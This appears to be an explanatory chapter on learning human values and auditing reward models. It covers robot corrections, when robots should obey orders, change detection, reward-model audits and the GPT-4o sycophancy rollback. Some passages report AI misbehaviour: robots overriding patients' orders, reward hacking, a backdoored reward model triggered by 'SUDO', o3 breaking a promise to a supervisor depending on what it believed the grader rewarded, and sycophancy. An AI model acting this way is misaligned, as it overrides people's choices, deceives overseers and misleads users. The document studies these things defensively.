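Here k is the number of dimensions in the push, and λ sets how much the model assumes people dislike effort. Someone who wants the cup lower will probably push straight down, so u is close to u* and the estimate is high. Someone who wants the cup upright may also lower it slightly by accident. That push takes more effort than is needed to lower the cup that much, so the estimate is low.

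Bobu and colleagues recruited another 12 people, who each tried to correct one thing while the robot followed a set path without learning. The researchers then analysed the recordings as if the robot's model had included different sets of features. The estimated β was significantly higher when the model included what the person was trying to correct (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct something outside the model still changed the features inside it, so a robot that treated every push as reliable would have learned things people did not mean to teach it.

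In the final study, 12 participants pushed a robot to correct it while it learned. It either carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle, and its model sometimes lacked the feature they were trying to correct. One version of the robot treated every push as fully reliable. The other estimated β and scaled down its update when the push probably concerned something outside its model. When the relevant feature was missing, the second version ended up significantly closer to the behaviour the researchers had specified (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, the two versions did not differ significantly (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the second version (p = 0.0046).

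These results are useful, but they cover only simple movements with a few features. The researchers showed participants the path they should teach, so the study didn't test people who were unsure what they wanted. The second version avoided drawing false conclusions, but it never learned the missing concern, so someone would still have to repair the model.

Bobu and colleagues think the biggest limitation is that a system with many hypotheses can usually find one that explains a given input. A richer model is less likely to leave out what people care about, but detecting an omission takes more data, and more varied data.

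### Which concern people neglected

A single β can show that something is wrong, but not which feature is involved. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own β. The method measures how much a feature varies between demonstrations. If someone always keeps a cup upright but carries it past a laptop at very different distances, they are probably not attending to the laptop. They may not care about it, or they may care but be busy with the cup. Since the demonstrations fit both explanations, the robot names the feature and asks for more demonstrations.

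In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, telling participants which feature the robot was unsure about led to better inferred rewards than asking for more demonstrations without explanation. Letting participants watch the robot's flawed behaviour first didn't help, and they often misidentified the problem, so people can see that a system is going wrong and still correct the wrong thing. However, the benefit of the explanations depended partly on how the researchers weighted the new demonstrations, and the differences were no longer significant when they used the same weighting in every condition. The robot also always named the right feature, so the study didn't test how well the method finds it.

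Asking people for comparisons can save them some of the effort of guiding the arm again. Merker and colleagues compared workload scores from two groups of 12, and physical demand was 3.8 for answering comparisons and 31.7 for guiding the arm. But the method can only flag features already on its list, so the robot can't ask about pain relief if the list leaves it out.

### When to follow an order

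An order is evidence about what someone wants, but it may also be a mistake. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives an order in each round and decides whether to follow it. As in an assistance game, the two share a reward function that only the person knows. The person's orders follow the Boltzmann formula, so they are usually good and sometimes wrong. Milli and colleagues define obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order, and autonomy advantage as

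expected reward from the robot's action − expected reward from following the order

An obedient robot repeats every mistake a person makes, while a robot that learns from past orders can work out what the person generally wants and correct the occasional slip. For example, a patient who cares most about length of life orders aggressive treatment, which is worth 2 to them, 88% of the time, so an obedient robot earns an average reward of 1.76. A robot that has learned the patient's values would always choose aggressive treatment and earn 2, which gives it an autonomy advantage of 0.24.

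Milli and colleagues prove that, with a correct model, the ideal learner never does worse in expectation than an obedient robot, because it can always follow the order and does something else only when it expects a better result. Obedience is ideal only if the person never makes mistakes. The more mistakes they make, the more the robot can eventually gain from autonomy, but the longer it takes to learn, because each order is weaker evidence. If the patient's β were 0.5, they would order aggressive treatment only 73% of the time. The possible advantage would rise to 0.54, but the assistant would need twice as many orders to reach the same odds.

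The argument counts only the outcome of each decision and gives no weight to the patient's right to make it. It also depends heavily on the model. If the patient whose daughter has now married starts ordering comfort care after ten orders for aggressive treatment, the assistant would treat the first nine orders for comfort care as slips and override them.

Milli and colleagues found this pattern in simulations with ten possible actions and a reward function based on ten features. When the robot's model lacked some of the features, it disobeyed more often than it would have with the right model, and it could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When its model contained extra, irrelevant features, it was more obedient than it should have been, but it still did better than a robot that always obeyed.

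For example, suppose a robot is choosing between three doses of a drug, and its model includes only pain relief, which increases in equal steps with the dose. The highest dose is best if relief is good and the lowest is best if relief is bad, so no weight on relief makes the middle dose the single best choice. The robot will therefore never choose the middle dose over both of the others, even if the patient orders it every time. If the model also includes drowsiness, which increases faster than relief as the dose rises, some combinations of weights make the middle dose best. The robot can then make sense of the order and follow it. Extra features also give the robot more ways to explain an order as something other than a mistake.

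Milli and colleagues used this to design a test. Their robot chooses the reward function that makes the orders so far most probable, with a limit on the size of the weights. They prove that, if the limit is large enough, the robot will follow the person's first order whenever some reward function in its model makes that order best. If the robot often disobeys first orders, that is therefore a sign that its model is missing something. An ideal Bayesian learner may disobey a first order even when its model is correct, because its prior can outweigh a single order.

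The robot first follows every order for a trial period. For each order, it fits a reward function to that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action. If it would have disobeyed more than a small share of the orders, it stays obedient after the trial. Otherwise it starts acting on its own estimate. With a trial of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

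The test can find a poor fit before the robot has overridden anyone. But it wouldn't help the care-planning assistant, because each treatment is best under one of the assistant's two hypotheses, so every order passes. The assistant can detect the change in the patient's orders after the wedding only by considering the orders together. Neither kind of test detects the false belief about pain relief. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should prefer models with too many features to models with too few, and should make robots lean towards obedience while their models are still unreliable.

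### How many complaints an alarm needs

A hospital that uses the assistant for many patients can also watch the overall complaint rate for signs of a fault, such as one introduced by a software update. Sequential change detection is the study of how to detect quickly, from a stream of observations, that the process producing them has changed. The detection delay is the number of observations between the change and the alarm.

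Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain a standard method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It keeps a running total, W, and updates it after each observation x:

new W = max(0, old W + log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)))

Here f₀(x) is the probability of the observation before the change and f₁(x) is its probability afterwards. Suppose complaints normally follow 2% of the assistant's recommendations and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 4%. Each complaint adds log(4%/2%), or 0.69, to the total, and each recommendation without a complaint subtracts 0.02. The total tends to fall back to zero at the normal rate and to climb after a rise to 4%. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold.

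A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The average time to a false alarm is at least the exponential of the threshold, according to a bound in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019). A threshold of 11.5 therefore gives an average of at least about 100,000 recommendations before a false alarm. When false alarms are this rare,

detection delay ≈ threshold / KL divergence

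The KL divergence here is the average amount that each observation adds to the total after the change. It depends strongly on the size of the change:

| Complaint rate after the change | KL divergence from a 2% rate | Recommendations before the alarm | Complaints by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.0022 | about 5,190 | 156 |
| 4% | 0.0079 | about 1,450 | 58 |
| 10% | 0.084 | about 136 | 14 |
| 20% | 0.298 | about 39 | 8 |

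At 50 recommendations a day, the hospital would detect a rise to 20% within a day but would take about a month to detect a rise to 4%. Xie and colleagues describe a proof that, when false alarms are rare, no method with the same rate of false alarms can detect a change much sooner. Lowering the threshold to 9.2 would allow ten times as many false alarms but shorten the delay by only a fifth.

These figures assume that the hospital knows the complaint rates before and after the change. It can measure the first but has to guess the second. A detector set for 4% would take about 94 recommendations to detect a rise to 20%, instead of 39. Guessing too high is much worse, because the total in a detector set for 20% would tend to fall at a true rate of 4%, so it might not raise an alarm for a very long time. If the normal rate were really 3% instead of 2%, a detector set for a rise from 2% to 4%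 would produce a false alarm every few thousand recommendations.

The basic method also assumes that observations are independent. In a detector set for 20%, five complaints in a row reach the threshold. With independent patients and a 2% complaint rate, the chance that any given five recommendations all lead to complaints is about 3 in a billion. But one angry family could easily make five complaints about the same afternoon. Xie and colleagues cover extensions to dependent data.

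### Harm that nobody reports

Harm affects the detector only through complaints. Suppose an update causes the assistant to recommend the wrong treatment to 18% of patients. If all of them complain, the complaint rate rises from 2% to 20%, and the alarm sounds after about 39 recommendations, when about 7 patients have received bad advice. If only one in nine complains, the rate rises to 4%, and the alarm sounds after about 1,450 recommendations, when about 260 patients have received bad advice.

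If none of them complains, the observations look the same before and after the update. The KL divergence is then zero, the formula gives an infinite delay, and any alarm is false. This could easily happen with the patient who is wrong about comfort care. They asked for aggressive treatment and got it, so they have no obvious reason to complain. The detector also can't detect a fault that has been there since the assistant's first day, because the hospital's normal complaint rate already includes the fault's effects.

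Late complaints are a problem even when everyone complains. If patients take six weeks to realise they had the wrong treatment, the assistant will make another 2,100 recommendations before the first complaint arrives, however quickly the detector responds after that.

The hospital can catch more of the errors that complaints might never reveal by looking for problems itself. It could inspect the learned reward function directly, or have a nurse ask a random sample of patients what they think each treatment involves. If the share of interviews that revealed a mistaken recommendation rose from 2% to 20%, the detector would need about 39 interviews to flag the increase. At one interview for every 20 patients, that would take 780 patients, or about 16 days.

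## Auditing a learned reward model

Interviews with patients test the assistant's advice after they have received it, but developers can also test a reward model before anyone relies on it, and again while a language model trains against its scores. No single weight in the network stands for "length of life" or "comfort", so an auditor can't read the model's values directly and has to compare its scores with a standard, such as fresh human judgements, known correct answers or the scores of other models. The comparison can reveal only errors that the standard doesn't share.

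### Agreement with held-out judgements

The basic check uses comparisons that developers kept out of training. The auditor counts how often the reward model gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) assembled 16,038 such pairs from the votes of 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models. Other benchmarks cover chat, safety, mathematics and coding at varying levels of difficulty. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, compared reward models on three of them:

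| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1% | 73.8% | 70.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 94.3% | 70.0% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 86.7% | 72.5% | 59.8% |
| CAMEL, immediate verdict | 90.5% | 74.8% | 65.2% |
| CAMEL, verdict after written reflection | 92.8% | 84.2% | 71.6% |

A high score on one benchmark is weak evidence of a high score on another. The best model on RewardBench scores more than ten points below CAMEL on RM-Bench. Averages also hide weak areas. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 87.0% overall on RewardBench 2, with 95.1% on safety but only 61.2% on following precise instructions. The same model agreed with the annotators on 61.9% of harmlessness comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic.

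Zhu and colleagues found that a judge model's confidence helps locate its mistakes. They measure confidence by the margin |log(P(A)/P(B))|, where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities the judge assigns to the two possible verdicts. Accuracy rose steeply with this margin, so an auditor with a limited budget could have people check the low-margin pairs first. But the margin predicts whether the judge agrees with the labels, which can themselves be wrong.

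Suppose the hospital trains a reward model on annotators' choices between treatment plans for comfort-first patients, and the annotators all wrongly believe that comfort care rules out pain relief. They choose as if the reward for aggressive treatment were 2 higher. The usual test of accuracy on held-out choices would select a model that has learned their mistake, which matches 88% of those choices, over one with the correct ranking, which matches only 12%.

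One remedy is to give human judges more information. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared three ways of collecting human labels to improve a reward model that averaged 71.0. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels added 0.4 points. Adding guidelines and notes on each task raised the gain to 1.1 points, and a full protocol that also gave annotators search engines and language models raised it to 3.2. These labels were used for training, but the same help would probably improve test labels too.

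### Pairs that differ in one trait

The responses in an ordinary comparison differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show why one scored well. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs of responses that differ mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. A language model rewrote a response to exaggerate the trait, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions had artifacts of rewriting. For each trait, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority verdict served as the standard.

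One study measured how often a reward model preferred the exaggerated version of an answer and how often its choice conflicted with the human majority, which it called skew and miscalibration respectively. An auditor needs both measures because a reward model could prefer flattering answers as often as people do but on different questions, which skew alone would not reveal.

On average, the models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The four reward models in the study had conflict rates above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists, which people also liked. Language models used as judges preferred the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. With 100 pairs per trait, the margin of error on a single model's rate is up to about ten percentage points, so the test can detect a strong bias but may miss a weak one.

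The training data was part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, annotators chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two had any. The reward models amplified this slight preference. Across the matched pairs, the traits had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

This method needs a list of traits to test, and several recent systems try to extend the list automatically. *BiasScope* (2026) starts with seven known biases and uses a language model to look for more. It tests them on questions with objectively correct answers, because people's preferences could contain the same biases. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations for 50 pairs scored by one reward model and identifies six suspected biases, including biases towards prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty.

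Testing more traits for bias produces more false alarms. If an auditor tests 200 harmless traits at the usual 5% significance level, about ten will look like biases by chance. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which searches for hidden biases in language models' decisions, corrects its statistical tests for the number of candidate biases.

### Describing what the data reward

An auditor can also examine the comparisons before anyone trains on them. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that re-expresses another network's internal numbers as many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name. The method finds the features that predict annotators' choices and describes them in words. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*,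 an earlier workshop paper that used the same approach, found that five to ten such descriptions accounted for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets.

The method separates what annotators prefer from what the dataset can measure. If all the treatment plans in the hospital's data describe pain relief the same way, the data can't show whether annotators care about it. A reward model trained on that data will still score a plan that mentions pain relief.

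Movva and colleagues also found that users of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. A reward model that learned this preference could score well on held-out votes from the same users. The 2024 benchmark excluded conversations flagged by a moderation filter, which should reduce the problem, but the kinds of content the filter can't detect would remain.

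*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses a set of comparisons into a short list of written principles. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) looks for traits that the labels favour only in certain kinds of conversation, such as caution, which might be sensible in medical answers but irritating in recipes. It ranks these effects by size and keeps those that have the same direction in two separate halves of the data. This check is weak by itself because an effect that is pure noise passes it half the time.

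A person still has to decide whether a preference in any of these descriptions is a fault. For example, a reward model that "prefers aggressive treatment" could have learned what patients want or picked up a misunderstanding from annotators.

### Searching for answers the model misjudges

Training against a reward model searches for high-scoring answers, so it may uncover mistakes in the reward model that a random sample of answers would miss. An auditor can run a similar search before training.

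*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) uses the reward model to guide a search for answers that it scores wrongly. The search for good answers with low scores starts with a language model that has learned to write good answers. At each step, the search picks one of the language model's most likely next words that lowers the score while keeping the text fluent. The search for bad answers with high scores uses a language model trained on reversed preferences and picks words that raise the score. A changed good answer counts as a failure if it scores below the original bad answer, and a changed bad answer counts as a failure if it scores above the original good one.

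The test of this search used 512 examples from each of two safety datasets. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 checked whether the good answers were still good and the bad ones still bad. The search found underrated good answers more effectively than random changes or prompts based on a list of traits. It was only about as effective as those simpler methods at finding overrated bad answers, and it covered fewer cases.

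*Preference Instability in Reward Models* looks for small changes that reverse a correct ranking. One search finds the words that most influence the score difference, uses GPT-4o to rephrase them without changing the meaning, and repeats this up to 15 times. It reversed 41.0% of the Skywork model's correct rankings on the Anthropic data, and 53.2% for Beaver-7B, a reward model trained for safety. Another test adds a false warning to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one. It reversed 36.0% for Skywork and 76.0% for Beaver-7B, but it is weaker evidence of a fault, since a person might reasonably prefer an answer without a false warning.

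These rates come from determined searches for failures, so they overstate how often ordinary rewording would change a ranking. There are also faults that such searches cannot find. In a model that researchers had poisoned during training, adding the word "SUDO" to the prompt reversed 92.5% of correct rankings, but the testers already knew which word to add.

### Warning signs inside the network

The same paper describes a detector trained to recognise reversed rankings from the reward model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder converts the activity for each response into 16,384 features. The detector uses the difference between the two responses on every feature to estimate whether someone has altered the pair to reverse its ranking. The researchers trained it on 70% of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

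| Change to the Skywork model's pairs | Accuracy from raw activity | Accuracy from autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased by GPT-4o, as in training | 50.9% | 94.6% |
| Rephrased by Claude, not seen in training | 53.5% | 72.5% |
| Added phrases of the kind used in training | 68.9% | 93.9% |
| Added phrases in a new style | 54.9% | 83.1% |

The autoencoder features clearly help, but changing the rewriter removed about half of the detector's advantage over guessing. The detector had probably learned to rely partly on GPT-4o's style.

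*Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports overall accuracy but not a separate false alarm rate, and in use most alarms could be false. If 1% of pairs are altered and the detector is right 94.6% of the time on both altered and unaltered pairs, only 15% of its alarms would be genuine. At 72.5% accuracy, fewer than 3% would be. The detector also recognises only unstable rankings, so it would miss a reward model that always ranks aggressive treatment too high, regardless of how the plan is worded.

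Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, watch for trouble during training instead. They look for reward hacking, in which a language model learns to produce responses that score well without being good. Their reward model, InfoRM, passes each response through an information bottleneck, a compressed representation that should keep only what helps to predict preferences. Training maximises

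I(S; Y) − w · I(X; S | Y)

Here X is the pair of responses, S is the compressed representation and Y is the human preference. I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and w sets the penalty for keeping irrelevant detail.

The detector first records where responses from the language model normally fall in this compressed space before reinforcement learning begins. For each later response, with representation s, it calculates

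D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

where μ is the average of the earlier responses and Σ describes how they vary. The same deviation counts for more in a direction where ordinary responses vary little. If those responses follow a bell curve in every direction, a standard formula gives the probability that an ordinary response would be at least this far out. The detector flags the response when that probability is below 1%, and developers track the share of flagged responses as training continues.

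By design, about 10 in every 1,000 ordinary responses should cause false alarms, so 30 alarms in 1,000 responses would be hard to explain by chance. The real false-alarm rate could be higher, because Miao and colleagues discard extreme responses before they estimate the normal range. A developer can check the rate with fresh responses from the original language model.

In tests with four language models trained with a standard reward model, the share of responses flagged stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. This matched GPT-4's assessments, in which response quality fell late in training. GPT-4 separately labelled overcautious, repetitive or off-the-point responses as hacked, and these were consistently outliers. Outliers in a standard reward model's internal representation were not a reliable sign of hacking, so developers can't simply add the detector to any existing reward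 model.

Checking for unusual responses can flag good ones and miss bad ones. If the original language model already made the same mistake about comfort care as the annotators, plans containing that mistake would fall well within the normal range. GPT-4's labels are also an imperfect standard, because Bharadwaj and colleagues found biases in language models used as judges.

### When several reward models agree

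A developer can train several reward models, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement between them as a warning. The ensemble can also supply the training score, which can be the members' average, their lowest score, or an average that is reduced when they disagree. In one of Miao and colleagues' comparisons, GPT-4 preferred responses from a model trained with InfoRM in 63.6% of cases and those from a model trained with a single standard reward model in 7.6%. Against an ensemble that used the lowest score, the figures were 49.1% and 16.3%, so the ensemble closed part of the gap.

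Ensembles can't remove a mistake that all their members share. Suppose each member's error is a shared part, with variance a, plus an independent part, with variance b. Averaging n members gives

variance of the ensemble's error = a + b/n

The disagreement between members depends only on b. If a and b are both 1, using five members reduces the variance from 2 to 1.2, but adding more can never reduce it below 1. Five reward models trained on the hospital's mistaken annotators might put aggressive treatment ahead by between 1.9 and 2.1, when comfort care should be ahead by 2. Their close agreement would look reassuring, but even the lowest of the five estimates would put the wrong treatment first.

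The four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested differed in size and came from two model families, but all four had learned from the same set of comparisons. A fifth model trained on those comparisons would be poor evidence about whether jargon deserves a higher score.

Models trained on other data are more useful. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested a reward model on 1,000 prompts, each with two similar responses, only one containing the word "AI". The model scored that response higher 76.9% of the time, while four reward models from other sources more often scored the other response higher. But separate developers may use similar data or hire annotators with similar beliefs. For the hospital, a small set of judgements from patients who have had both treatments properly explained would be more useful than another model that gives the same result.

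### Good values or sensitivity to the grader

A language model can also pass an audit by tailoring its behaviour to what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. When the grader rewards what developers intend, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

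The researchers change the model's beliefs about the grader's preferences and observe whether its behaviour changes to match. They do this by training the model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that describe those preferences. Describing them in a prompt doesn't work well, because capable models may recognise a test.

Changing one belief isn't enough. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style, it may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. The researchers therefore train two copies with opposite beliefs. In one, the grader wants style f and users or developers want the alternative. In the other, the preferences are reversed. Then

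grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants it − rate of f when the others want it

A positive gap means the model favors the grader. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader generally grew during training, though the strength of the trend varied. Its preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

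In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

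The late version's honesty depended heavily on thinking that the grader rewarded honesty. It broke promises 9% of the time when it thought so and 87% of the time under the other belief, which was close to its rate before the researchers changed its beliefs. An auditor who saw only the 9% might conclude that it was fairly honest. The early version broke fewer promises than before under both beliefs, perhaps because the documents drew attention to honesty in general.

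Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. The average grader gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and 86 points for a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a post on the same study, reports a much smaller change for a Kimi K2.5 model that had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

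The tests used mostly coding tasks and versions of o3 without safety training, so the results don't show how often released assistants behave this way. The invented documents could also favour one party in ways the researchers didn't notice. The grader in those documents checked code automatically, whereas the hospital's reward model stands in for people's judgements. Still, the hospital's developers could adapt the test by training one copy of the assistant to believe that its grader rewards explaining comfort care fully, and another to believe that it rewards quick decisions. If only the first copy explained pain relief properly, a good score on the hospital's usual tests would be weak evidence of how the assistant would treat patients when it thought nobody was grading it.

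## Correcting the value model

Once an alarm or an audit has revealed a fault, people first have to contain the harm, for example by switching the assistant off. They then have to repair the cause so that the assistant can go back to work without making the same mistake.

Suppose an update causes the assistant to give 9 wrong recommendations a day. The hospital notices after one day, and finding and fixing the cause takes another 30. If the hospital switches the assistant off a day after noticing, 18 patients get bad advice. If it leaves the assistant running until the repair is ready, 279 do. In general,

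patients harmed = errors per day × (days to detect + days to contain)

If containment is complete, a slow repair leaves patients without the assistant for longer but harms nobody else through its advice.

Containment needs a switch that doctors can use without calling a developer, someone with the authority to use it on incomplete evidence, and a list of actions the assistant has already started, such as booking operations for tomorrow. It may also need a saved earlier version to replace the current one, but this replacement, called a rollback, works only if the earlier version lacks the fault. Since its first day, the assistant has misread patients who have mistaken beliefs about pain relief, so the hospital would instead have to stop its bookings or have a doctor confirm each one.

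To repair the value model, developers need records of what each patient chose, which options they saw and what anyone had told them about those options. If the assistant kept only its latest probabilities, nobody could reinterpret the choices behind them. Developers also need test cases they haven't used for the repair. The system also has to let people change it, which is a separate problem.

### Matching the repair to the error

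| What is wrong | Repair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the evidence is misleading | Give it less weight or discard it | Ignore choices the patient made before anyone explained comfort care |
| The behavioural model leaves something out | Change the model and reinterpret the old evidence | Allow for patients who are wrong about comfort care |
| The hypothesis space lacks something people care about | Add the missing feature | Include the date of the daughter's wedding |
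| The people judging were misinformed | Collect new judgements | Explain pain relief to the annotators and ask them again |
| A trained network has absorbed the error | Correct the data and retrain | Train a new reward model, then retrain the assistant against it |

Observing more choices of aggressive treatment can't correct the error caused by the patient's false belief. Even when the model accounts for that belief, the probability of "length of life first" stays at 82%, because mistaken patients make the same choices as patients who put length of life first.

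A patient may decline comfort care because they put length of life first, or because they put comfort first but wrongly believe that comfort care excludes pain relief. The assistant can help tell these apart by asking whether comfort care includes pain relief. Suppose patients with the mistaken belief say no 95% of the time, and other patients say no 10% of the time. If this patient says yes, the probability that they put length of life first rises to 99%, and if they say no, it falls to 32%. A doctor can then explain what comfort care involves and let the patient choose again. If the patient now chooses comfort care, the probability that they put comfort first is 94%.

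The question works only because the designer also changed the model. The answer would be equally likely under both of the original model's hypotheses, so the assistant would still assign 99.75% probability to "length of life first".

Discarding the three earlier choices is simpler. It returns the original assistant to a probability of 50%, and one choice made after the explanation raises that to 88%. But the assistant also loses good evidence if the patient understood comfort care all along. In their work on targeted questions, Merker and colleagues found that much of the improvement came from removing misleading evidence about features that people had neglected while teaching. A version that kept this evidence and only played down irrelevant features did better than the standard method but worse than the full one.

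### Teaching a missing feature

If the hypothesis space lacks a feature that people care about, reweighting the evidence can't add it. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, had people teach a robot the missing feature directly. To teach it about being too close to a laptop, a person holds the robot's arm above the laptop and then moves the arm away until the distance seems safe. This movement is a feature trace, a path along which the feature steadily decreases, and the person doesn't have to assign the feature any numerical values.

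Every point on a trace should score higher than every later point, so a trace of 31 points, the average length in the main experiments, provides 465 comparisons. A small neural network learns from these comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula, as reward models do. Training also pushes the scores of all traces toward the same high value at the start and the same low value at the end.

When someone pushes the robot's arm and none of its features explains the push well, its situational confidence is low and it asks for traces. It learns a new feature from the traces, adds the feature to the reward function with a weight of zero, and then uses the original push to adjust that weight.

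An expert could teach simple features, such as height above a table, with four traces. Twelve people with technical backgrounds taught three features in a simulator, and the learned features were much closer to the intended ones than an untrained network was. Bobu and colleagues then tested robots that knew two of three features. Teaching the third separately gave more accurate reward functions than training a deep network on full demonstrations, even when novices did the teaching. When the robot had to learn every feature from novices, this advantage was no longer reliable, although the deep network in that comparison had learned from an expert using the real arm. The evidence is therefore stronger for using the method to add one missing feature than for having novices build a whole value model with it.

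The researchers told people which feature to teach, so the study didn't test whether users could identify the missing feature themselves. Bobu and colleagues also cite comfort as an example of a feature so abstract that people might not know how to teach it, which is a problem for the care-planning assistant. The hospital could ask patients to rank ten recent days from most to least comfortable, which would provide 45 pairwise comparisons, but this method would need testing.

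For the patient with the June wedding, the missing feature is whether the wedding has happened. The patient chose aggressive treatment ten times before it and comfort care ten times after it, which left the old model at even odds between its two hypotheses. With the new feature, the same 20 choices favour "length of life until the wedding, then comfort" over either old hypothesis by about 485 million to 1. That figure overstates the evidence, because the designer thought of the new hypothesis after seeing the choices, and someone who tries enough dates can find one that fits by chance. The designer should check the hypothesis against the patient's next few choices, or ask the patient.

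### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One well-documented case of containment and repair at scale involved an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy more narrowly, as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

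OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in the weights can make training reward flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering answer 2 points above the honest one. If ratings carry 30% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.1 points. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2.

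Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed test questions, generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, which give the new version to a small group of users and compare their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because users liked the model. The A/B tests were poorly suited to revealing the problem because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped cause it.

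| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Recognised the problem and, late that night, changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in every conversation |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published its detailed account while still investigating the cause |

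Detection took about three days from the start of the release, but that count understates the delay because the testers' unease was a warning before any harm occurred. The system prompt reduced much of the harm within hours, and the rollback completed containment about two days after detection. Repair took longer. On 2 May users were still on the earlier version, and neither of OpenAI's two statements gives a date for a corrected one. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

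In that statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the later account, it promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Most of these changes should help catch faults before release, but the change in how OpenAI weights feedback addresses the cause most directly.

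### Sycophancy in 2026

Later models have improved on some simple tests, but the wider problem remains. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 published findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception had largely disappeared, including the tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. But the tendency to praise whatever the user prefers had grown stronger.

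*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used longer conversations, in which a simulated user sent five messages and kept pressing for a particular answer. Eight current models showed sycophancy in 26.2% to 64.4% of 390 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 27.4%. The most common fault was giving up a well-supported position under pressure, and 94% of the failures came after the model's first reply. These later failures may explain much of the apparent conflict with Queen and Zou, since a model can withstand one challenge and still give way to the fourth. The rates don't show how often ordinary conversations go wrong, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and favoured the one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had failed.

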